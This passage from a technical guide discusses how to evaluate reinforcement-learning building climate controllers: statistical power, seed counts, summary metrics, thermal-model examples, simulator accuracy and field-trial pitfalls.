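In the season test, ordinary QMIX scored 0.895 ± 0.008 and the total-variation version scored 0.916 ± 0.006. The gain is 0.021, with a standard error of √(0.008² + 0.006²) = 0.010. With 7.4 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is the gain ± 2.34 standard errors, or −0.002 to 0.044. The next table repeats the calculation for all six gains of the total-variation version. Its last column shows the estimated number of runs each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of the reported size.

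| Test | Scheme | Gain | 95% interval | p-value | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson season | VDN | 0.021 | −0.013 to 0.055 | 0.19 | 20 |
| Tucson season | QMIX | 0.021 | −0.002 to 0.044 | 0.07 | 10 |
| Tucson season | QTRAN | 0.045 | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.28 | 28 |
| New York, combined | VDN | 0.187 | 0.04 to 0.33 | 0.02 | 6 |
| New York, combined | QMIX | 0.042 | −0.12 to 0.21 | 0.57 | 110 |
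| New York, combined | QTRAN | 0.079 | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.31 | 34 |

Only VDN's gain in New York passes the 5% threshold. But if none of the methods had any real effect, six independent tests would have a 26% chance of producing at least one such result. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/6 = 0.008. VDN's p-value of 0.02 is above that. None of the ρ-contamination version's six gains passes even the uncorrected threshold.

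Robust training may still have an effect. The interval for QMIX in New York runs from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.21, so the data are compatible with a large benefit as well as with none. All six total-variation gains are also positive, although the two results for each scheme probably come from the same trained policies and so are not independent.

Averaging the gains over the three schemes uses the data more efficiently. The average gain is 0.10 in New York (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.19) and 0.03 in the season test (−0.004 to 0.06). The New York average is reasonable evidence that the total-variation version helped there, but this analysis was chosen after the results were known, and VDN accounts for three-fifths of the total gain.

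The check is also conservative if the runs were paired. If ordinary and robust QMIX used the same five seeds and their season scores had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the gain would be 0.001 to 0.041, which just excludes zero. Determining whether this is the case would require the scores of the individual runs, because the published means and standard errors are not enough.

All these intervals describe variation between training runs. Qu and colleagues do not say whether the runs shared test days. If they did, the intervals leave out variation between days and apply only to the days in the test. Either way, they do not show how the gain would vary between cities.

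### Calculating the number of runs in advance

The figures in the last column of the table come from a standard power calculation. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs per method is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²)/Δ²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs and Δ is the true difference. For small samples, adding one or two runs makes up for the use of a t-distribution. In the season test, the two QMIX versions have standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.013, and a gain of 0.021 needs about 10 runs of each. In the combined test, the standard deviations are 0.116 and 0.107. Although the gain there is twice as large, it needs about 110 runs of each. That is 132,000 training episodes for one comparison, while all the training for Qu and colleagues' building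 experiments took 36,000.

Because Δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, gives figures for a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, as in the example at the start of this section. It takes 16 runs per method to detect a difference of 0.05, 44 to detect 0.03, and about 99 to detect 0.02.

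The designer should base Δ on the smallest gain that would matter to a building owner, not on a gain already observed. An observed gain that attracted attention is likely to be an overestimate, and using it as Δ would lead to too few runs. If the smallest gain that matters in New York is 0.05, or about 1.6 less penalty per step, comparing the two QMIX versions would take about 80 runs of each.

The standard deviations have to come from a pilot study, and a small pilot estimates them poorly. With five runs of each method and roughly normal scores, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly four times the estimate. The number of runs needed for QMIX's season gain, estimated at 10, could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 35.

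Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give an example of how a small pilot can lead to too few runs. Suppose two methods differ by 0.9 standard deviations. A designer who knew the true standard deviation would choose 17 runs per method for a one-sided test, but one whose five-run pilot underestimated it by 40%, a large but possible error, would choose seven. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the calculation gives. If 20 pilot runs aren't feasible, the designer can repeat the calculation with 1.5 times the estimated standard deviation to check whether the planned number of runs would still be enough.

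### What studies of random seeds have found

Colas and colleagues also show how easily five runs can mislead. They compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running robot, and Welch's test found a significant difference between the sets (p = 0.031).

To find out how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested whether the groups differed. With five runs in each group, Welch's test found a false difference slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, did so about 10% of the time. Five runs are too few to represent the full range of outcomes, so resampling them underestimates the uncertainty. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

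In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as training runs are added. They built a fast simulator for robots that must obey safety limits and ran eight learning methods 20 times on each of eight tasks. The 95% interval for a final score averaged ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. They describe the improvement beyond five runs as small, though they used ten for their main results.

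The table shows how far a 95% interval extends either side of the mean, in multiples of the standard deviation between runs. The interval narrows quickly over the first few added runs, partly because the t-distribution makes intervals much wider for very small samples.

| Training runs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the interval | 9.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Going from five runs to 20 still cuts the width of the confidence interval by more than half. Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on how large a difference the test needs to detect. If five runs give each of two methods an interval of ±22%, the difference between them is uncertain by roughly a quarter of the mean score. In that case, five runs are enough to detect a doubling of performance but not a gain of 10%.

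Tomilin and colleagues' averages also hide big differences between tasks. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about ±30% with 20 runs, because training occasionally failed altogether. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree, and it gave no sign that later runs would differ. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few when the scores are heavily skewed. A climate test is likely to produce skewed scores if most policies perform adequately in the new city and a few fail badly.

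The highest estimate comes from Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 simple environments, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs, calculated bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's average over all the environments, and counted how often the intervals missed the truth. When every environment had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only with more than 100 runs per algorithm in each environment. (A caption in the same paper puts the threshold at 50 for one equal-weight scheme.)

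This is compatible with the results from CRAX because the two studies set different standards. Tomilin and colleagues looked at when the average interval stops narrowing quickly. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, which is much harder than comparing two methods in one city. They also found that algorithms with very different scores were easier to tell apart, and that adding environments reduced uncertainty in the overall average.

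The choice of score also affects how many runs are needed. Besides final success rates, Reveron-Fonseca recorded whether each run had learned the task, defined as passing a threshold in two evaluations in a row. When the same saved policies were rerun on the evaluation maps with different random actions, this yes-or-no verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take 11 paired runs using the final success rate but 93 using the verdict. For a building, the average number of degrees outside the comfort range will usually require fewer runs than a verdict of "comfortable" or "not comfortable".

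### Summarising results from several climates

If a reliable answer takes 100 runs, most laboratories cannot get one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) accept that researchers will often have only three to ten runs, and propose better ways to report them. Their software, rliable, is now commonly used for this. They designed it for suites of many separate tasks, such as 26 Atari games, so a few of its methods need changes for a climate test.

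Its main summary is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. A few extreme scores have little influence on the result, which is more precise than a median. But the discarded scores may be the ones that matter most in a climate test. Six cities with five runs each give 30 scores, so the interquartile mean drops the lowest seven. If New York is the hardest city, all five of its scores could be dropped, along with two from the next hardest. Taking the interquartile mean within each city avoids this. It still hides the occasional failed run, so the worst run should be reported beside it.

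The optimality gap is safer for this purpose. It averages how far each score falls short of a chosen target and ignores any amount above it, so a very good result in Honolulu cannot make up for a bad one in New York. The target could be the score of a rule-based controller in each city.

rliable estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs separately for each task, which suits Atari because each game has its own training runs. In a climate test, the same trained policy is usually tested in every city, so a poor run tends to lower the scores in all of them. Resampling each city separately treats these related scores as independent. In the earlier example, with five runs and five climates, this would understate the run part of the standard error as 0.010 instead of 0.022. The tester should instead resample whole runs, keeping each run's scores from all the cities together, and should also resample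 the cities if the claim is about climates in general.

A performance profile shows the results in more detail by plotting, for every possible score, the share of runs that did better. If one method's curve is above the other's throughout, that method is better whichever score is used as the threshold. If the curves cross, one method may have a higher average but also more failures. In a climate test, plotting a separate profile for each city shows which cities those failures occur in.

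Another measure, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. This is close to what an owner who plans to train only one controller wants to know. If the scores are normally distributed and the published means and spreads are correct, a run of total-variation VDN would beat a run of ordinary VDN about 91% of the time in New York. For QMIX, the figure would be about 83% in the season test but only 60% in New York. Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements on the Procgen suite of computer games had a probability of improvement of only 50–70%.

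They also advise against sorting results into significant and not significant, because readers often wrongly conclude from a p-value above 5% that there was no effect. An interval gives the range of gains consistent with the data.

### When a few runs are enough

Five runs can be enough when the effect is large. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) makes a similar point about computer experiments in general: even ten seeds are enough if the effect is large compared with the noise. In Qu and colleagues' Tucson season test, for example, total-variation QMIX scored 0.417 more than GroupDR with QMIX, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.48 for the difference. Correcting for dozens of tests would not change the conclusion.

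The drop in ordinary VDN's score after the move to New York is just as clear, at 0.437 with an interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.55. Five runs were therefore enough to show that ordinary VDN performs badly on that New York test, though they could not show whether robust training improves QMIX there.

Even a large effect does not make up for testing in too few climates. An interval based on five runs in New York applies only to New York, however narrow it is. Boston may well give a similar result because its weather is similar, but that is a judgement about climates that more training runs in New York cannot test.

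A designer limited to five training runs can still learn more from them by testing every policy on every day of the weather file, using the same days for all methods, and adding test cities. None of this requires more training. Choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the average gain over the three schemes in New York, also helps because a single planned test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Publishing the score of every run in every city, with the seeds, takes little effort and would let other researchers pair the runs, check for failures that the average hides, and add runs of their own.

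## What a good score says about real deployment

A policy trained in Tucson may hold the temperature well in a simulation of New York, but a supplier who installs it in a New York office changes much more than the weather. In a simulator such as SustainGym, everything except the weather and the ground temperatures stays as it was in training:

- The building keeps the same walls, windows, heat capacity and equipment.
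- The occupants do not open windows or turn up the thermostat.
- The sensors report the true temperature, every command reaches the equipment at once, and nothing breaks.
- Electricity prices, if the reward includes them, follow the same tariff.
- Any error in the simulator affects the training and the test alike.

A good score is evidence that the policy copes with new weather while all these conditions hold.

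### Two policies with the same score

The heat equation for a single room shows how much a weather test can miss. Take the imaginary small-office room again, which exchanges about 31 watts with the outdoors for each degree of difference, and ignore the sun, the occupants and the ground. Suppose one policy looks only at the outdoor temperature and supplies exactly the heat that the room is about to lose:

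Q = (T_target − T_out)/R₀

R₀ is the thermal resistance of the training building. With this rule, a room that starts at the target stays there in any weather. A second policy uses the same formula but adds 1,200 watts of heating or cooling for each degree the room is off target. In the training building the room never leaves the target, so the correction is always zero, and the two policies take identical actions and earn identical scores in Tucson, New York and Fairbanks.

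In a building with a different resistance, R, the first policy lets the room settle at the wrong temperature:

T − T_target = (R/R₀ − 1)(T_target − T_out)

If the new building loses 30% more heat per degree, R/R₀ is 0.77. With a target of 22 °C, the rooms settle at these temperatures:

| Outdoor temperature (°C) | First policy (°C) | Second policy (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 14.6 | 21.8 |
| 0 | 16.9 | 21.8 |
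| 16 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

The first policy passes every weather test but fails in the leakier building. Testing in a hundred more climates would not distinguish it from the second policy, because R equals R₀ in all of them.

A trained network will usually fall between these two policies. Exploration during training pushes the room off target, which gives the agent a reason to learn the correction, but it may not learn a strong one. The building and the weather also interact, because the error in the formula is the product of the two differences, so a test of other buildings in mild weather would reveal little.

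Changing R would also test Qu and colleagues' robust methods more directly than changing the city does, because a different R changes how the building responds to the weather.

### Heat that builds up over several days

SustainGym starts every one-day episode with all zones at the target temperature. In a heavy building this can hide the effect of a long heatwave. Suppose the cooling equipment is running at full power but cannot keep up, and the building would eventually settle D degrees above the target. Its temperature after a time t is then

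T(t) − T_target = D(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The time constant τ equals R × C, where C is the heat capacity. If D is 6 °C and τ is three days, the building is 1.7 °C too warm after one day, 3.8 °C after three and 4.9 °C after five. The average error over the five days is 3.1 °C. Five separate one-day episodes in the same weather, each starting at the target temperature, would average only 0.9 °C of error.

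In SustainGym, longer episodes alone would not solve this problem. The imaginary room's heat capacity is that of the 300 cubic metres of air inside it, with nothing added for the walls, floor or furniture, so its time constant τ is only about 3.3 hours. The starting temperature therefore has little effect after about ten hours, but the room can also store almost no heat from one day to the next.

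Real buildings store much more heat. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, fitted a similar equation to a 208-square-metre house in Indiana. Their two estimates of its heat capacity were 4.8 and 6.5 kilowatt-hours per degree. Per square metre of floor, that is roughly 20 to 30 times the heat capacity of the imaginary room.

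Testing for heat build-up requires simulating a building with a realistic heat capacity for weeks without a reset. One continuous run from 1 January to 19 July takes no more computation than 200 one-day episodes. Each day also begins with the building as the policy left it, so the policy's earlier decisions affect its later results. If the building starts at an arbitrary temperature, discarding the first three thermal time constants (3τ) of the run removes about 95% of that temperature's effect.

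Policies with memory also need to be checked over long runs. Qu and colleagues trained their recurrent networks on one-day episodes of 288 steps, and the networks' memory might work poorly over a run of several months. The tester can clear the memory every midnight without resetting the building.

Scores from short episodes also leave out the heat needed to warm a building back to its starting temperature. An agent that lets the Indiana house finish 2 °C colder than it started avoids supplying about 13 kilowatt-hours of heat. If the next episode resets the house to its target temperature, the agent never has to supply that heat.

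### How accurate the simulator has to be

If policies behaved like the first one in the table, a simulator with a small error in R would be useless for training. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, reports a test of this in a real house. The researchers built four EnergyPlus models of the house with different insulation and air leakage. The models' heat loss coefficients differed by roughly 30% from one another. The researchers trained agents on each model by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each possible action, then ran the agents in simulation and in the house.

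All the agents kept the temperature within 1 °C of the target in both settings, even though they had learned different strategies. This would be expected if they had learned to correct the indoor temperature, as the second policy does. The real house also had more thermal mass than in the models, so it warmed up at a different rate, but the agents still controlled the temperature well. The researchers warn that model accuracy may matter more when a controller has to shift energy use to cheaper hours, since that depends on how long the building stores heat.

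A 1 °C band is also too wide to rank good controllers. On Qu and colleagues' scale, a constant 1 °C error in one zone lowers the score by about 0.03, which is more than the total-variation version's gains with VDN and QMIX in the Tucson season test.

Larger simplifications can ruin a policy. In *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kerr and Howard trained agents on four simplified models of a commercial building in New York State, using two weeks of temperatures from the heating season. The most detailed model represented the external walls, roof, floor and internal walls separately. The others left out one or more of these, and the simplest had only the external walls. Kerr and Howard then tested each agent for a week on a much more detailed simulation, using weather that was not in its training data.

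The agent trained on the most detailed of the four models followed the required daily temperature pattern, but with wider swings than the target allowed. The agents trained on the simpler models kept the building consistently too cold or too warm, which Kerr and Howard attribute to those models' poor representation of thermal mass. All the agents observed the indoor temperature, but this did not ensure that they learned to correct it adequately.

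The two studies suggest that an agent can tolerate a model that gets heat loss moderately wrong more easily than one that leaves out most of the heat storage. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one house and one simulated building. It still suggests that training in a simple simulator and scoring the policy in a more detailed one would be a useful test.

### Training on many buildings

Another way to handle uncertainty about the building is to vary it during training, which is called domain randomisation. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) describes NOMAD-RL, a controller meant to transfer between buildings without retuning. It adjusts the thermostat setting and leaves the existing controls to run the heat pump. Its recurrent network can use the building's recent behaviour to adapt to properties it cannot observe directly.

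Each training episode uses a different simulated zone, described by 25 numbers that cover the walls, the internal mass, the heat pump and the low-level controller. Drawing each number independently could produce absurd buildings, so the software learns which combinations to use. It gives each candidate building ξ a score:

U(ξ) = J(ξ) − λ₁C(ξ) − λ₂ log p(ξ)

J is the current policy's return in that building. C is a penalty for implausible buildings, such as those with unrealistic heat-pump efficiency or those that even a simple controller cannot keep comfortable. p is the current probability density of drawing the building, so the last term favours buildings that rarely come up. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two terms. The software shifts its draws towards buildings with high scores. Because a high return raises the score, training favours buildings that the policy already handles fairly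 well and spreads to others as the policy improves.

Boitel and Zhang compared this controller with MPC, a constant thermostat setting and an agent trained on a single zone. Their penalty score combines electricity, discomfort and time spent at the equipment's limits. The table converts their percentages to a scale on which the constant setting scores 100 in each test.

| Controller | Original zone | Zone with changed properties | Three connected zones |
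|---|---|---|---|
| Constant setting | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent trained on the original zone | 27 | 82 | – |
| NOMAD-RL | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| MPC | – | 27 | 28 |

NOMAD-RL cost 8.7% more than the ordinary agent in the original zone but 51.4% less in the changed one, because the ordinary agent lost most of its advantage over the constant setting when the building changed. That is a good trade-off for a supplier who plans to sell one controller for many buildings.

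The constant setting is a weak baseline because it doesn't adjust for electricity prices or let the temperature drift in empty rooms. The comparison in the middle column also uses only one sampled zone, and Boitel and Zhang describe the training as a preliminary run. If that zone lies within the range of buildings used in training, the comparison tests NOMAD-RL on a new building similar to those it trained on, but tests the ordinary agent far outside its training conditions. All the results come from simulation.

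Taboga and colleagues propose a similar approach with their large collection of simulated buildings, in which the designer trains a policy on a range of buildings meant to include the target. How well the policy works then depends on whether the range does include it. A designer can partly check this by holding out the leakiest or heaviest buildings, just as a climate test holds out the coldest city.

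### Two occupied homes

The most informative field comparison is by Mulayim and colleagues, who ran reinforcement learning and MPC in the same occupied house. Both controllers changed a heat pump's thermostat setting once an hour. MPC ran in February and March 2023 and the learning agent in January and February 2025, with 23 usable days for each. The researchers compared both with 65 days of ordinary operation.

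The agent had learned from records of the house in November 2023, without a simulator, and it updated itself every night. The trial therefore tested a changing policy rather than a frozen one, but on dates and weather that were not in the agent's initial training data.

| | Ordinary operation | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
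| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The second row excludes the saving from keeping the house cooler. This reduces the agent's saving from 20.9% to 8.0%, so more than half of the original saving probably came from lower indoor temperatures. Neither measure shows a clear difference in energy saving between the two controllers.

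Several of the agent's difficulties would not arise in a test on held-out weather. The agent used a temperature sensor in the return-air duct, but the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere and often stopped the heating sooner than the agent had planned. Failures of the network connection or the measuring system interrupted the trial five times, and about seven days were lost. The occupants reported discomfort three times. On two of those occasions the house was at 18 °C, the target they had chosen for that time, so a reward based on distance from the target would have recorded no discomfort.

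Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, took the more usual route and trained their agent in simulation before installing it. Their early tests covered changes in R, which a weather split leaves out. They made the walls and windows of a simulated house in Stockholm leakier, and the agent still kept the rooms comfortable. Temperatures strayed from the comfort range by an average of about 0.1 °C in most cases and about 0.5 °C in the worst, though the agent used more energy in every degraded version.

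The field trial used a new agent, trained on an EnergyPlus model of a three-storey home in Madrid. From 24 March to 5 April 2026, the agent controlled the home's heat pump water temperature and the underfloor heating valves in seven zones. The temperature stayed mostly within the occupants' chosen ranges, exceeding the upper limit in one zone by less than 1 °C. The trial had no baseline controller, so it does not show how much energy the agent saved, and the weather was too mild to show how the agent would cope with a cold January.

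The researchers did not train the policy further once it was in the home, but they had already corrected the simulator using what they learned there. Two of the planned sensor readings were unavailable, so they retrained the agents without them. Outdoor humidity and sunshine at the house differed substantially from the weather file, so they adjusted the simulated weather to match. They also had to add moisture spreading from showers through open bathroom doors. They report that the weather adjustment improved performance in the home. The home had therefore become a validation building, and the 13 days do not show how well the original simulator would have prepared an agent for it.

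### How field trials can mislead

Field results need as much care as simulated ones. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers covering 206 field tests, of which 23 used reinforcement learning. They judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could make their savings estimates unreliable. The table gives the review's average energy savings for commercial buildings, weighted by test length.

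| Choice in the trial | More reliable version | Less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Measured in a real building: 17% (66 tests) | Simulated: 23% (14 tests) |
| Area controlled | Whole building: 13% (26 tests) | Part of a building: 27% (40 tests) |
| Length | At least seven days: 15% (24 tests) | Less than seven days: 41% (4 tests) |

Khabbazi and colleagues suggest a physical reason for the last two differences. When a controller lets one floor cool down, that floor draws heat from the floors around it, which then need more heating. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. In a short trial, the controller can also use up heat stored in the building and leave the ordinary controls to replace it afterwards, much like an agent whose simulated episode ends at midnight. The 41% figure is based on only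 four tests, so it is a rough estimate.

Building models often have errors about as large as the 10–20% savings researchers hope to detect. Comparing a controller measured in a real building with a simulated one includes all of that error in the result. When both controllers run in the same simulator, as in Qu and colleagues' tests, some of the error cancels, but a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator will still look better than it is.

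After removing the doubtful tests, Khabbazi and colleagues found average cost savings of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Most of these results came from model predictive control (MPC), so they provide little evidence about learned policies. The researchers also found no clear relation between savings and climate, perhaps because too few comparable tests remained. Field evidence therefore cannot yet replace simulated climate tests.

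### Balloons that steer by the wind

Weather tests should predict real performance best where most of the uncertainty comes from the weather. High-altitude balloons, for example, drift with the wind and steer by rising or sinking into a layer where it blows in a useful direction. Loon, which used balloons to provide internet connections, wanted them to stay near a chosen point. Its engineers trained a controller in simulations based on past winds and then flew it on real balloons.

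Researchers added random noise to the simulated winds so that the balloon controller would meet a wider range of conditions, according to Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere*. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, balloons with the learned controller returned to position faster than balloons with a conventional one and used a similar amount of battery power. Loon later used a simulation-trained controller across its fleet, according to its *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

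Loon's success with balloons is good evidence that a policy can move from simulated to real weather. It is weaker evidence for buildings, because balloons made to one design resemble each other far more than offices do, and because buildings have occupants who open windows. Loon could also fly both controllers during the same experiment, whereas Mulayim and colleagues had to compare different winters in one house.

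Season also matters for balloons and is the subject of *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A short flight takes place within a single season, so a good average score over the year would be of little use to someone launching in the worst month.

### The missing comparison

To test whether held-out scores predict real performance, researchers could rank several controllers on unseen weather in simulation, install the same controllers in real buildings and compare the rankings. No published study appears to have done this for building control. Columbia's study ran the same agents in simulation and in a house, but all of them passed in both, so there were no rankings to compare. The Madrid trial installed only one agent.

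Such a study would take a long time. After 23 days in Indiana, the learning agent's estimated saving was 20.9%, with a 95% interval of about ±18 percentage points. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of days, reducing it to ±5 points would take about 295 days of heating under the agent and a similar increase in baseline days. That is two or three winters for one controller in one house. Even with four controllers, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

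By contrast, one test city in Qu and colleagues' design provides more than eight years of simulated operation. Researchers can test every policy on exactly the same weather without making any real occupant cold, and anyone with the code can repeat the test.

Weather tests are most useful for rejecting policies. If a policy lets a simulated building drift several degrees off target in New York, the supplier has good reason not to install it there, and has found this out without a field trial. The supplier still needs to check whether a fault in the simulator, such as a wrong ground temperature, caused the failure. A pass removes one reason for rejection but doesn't show how the policy would cope with the real building, its equipment and its occupants.

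### Tests that widen the claim

A designer can test most of the missing conditions in the same simulator, using policies that have already finished training.

| Added test | How to run it | What a pass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Other buildings | Change heat loss and heat capacity separately, for instance by 30% each way | The policy copes with buildings in that range |
| Long episodes | Run for weeks without a reset, in a building with realistic thermal mass | It copes with heat that builds up over days |
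| Sensor errors | Shift the indoor reading by 1 °C, delay it or drop some readings | It tolerates common sensor faults |
| Lost commands | Ignore occasional commands, including several hours in a row | It tolerates network failures |
| Occupants | Change the target during the day, add people and open windows | It copes with less predictable use |
| Other tariffs | Change the price and timing of electricity | Its savings do not depend on one tariff |
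| A second simulator | Train in one simulator and test in a more detailed one | The result does not depend on one simulator's errors |

Only some of these tests need severe weather. Extra heat loss does most harm when it is very cold or very hot, so the changed buildings are best tested in the most extreme test climates. A sensor that reads 1 °C too high would make the second policy in the heat-equation example keep the room almost 1 °C too cold in every climate, so one city is enough for that test. The same policy performed well in the leakier building, so passing one of these tests does not show that a policy would pass another.

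The ranges should come from the buildings where the supplier plans to install the controller. Insulation surveys, a few weeks of temperature records and a log of network failures would help to set them. As with climates, the designer should keep some buildings and faults out of tuning.

Claiming savings in real buildings still requires a field trial. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend measuring a baseline in the same building or a similar one nearby, controlling the whole building or accounting for heat from adjacent rooms, and running the new controller for at least a week and preferably a month or more. Alternating the new controller with the old one tests both across the season, but each starts with the heat left in the building from the other's run. If the building takes three days to settle after a switch, a week-long run provides only four days of usable data.
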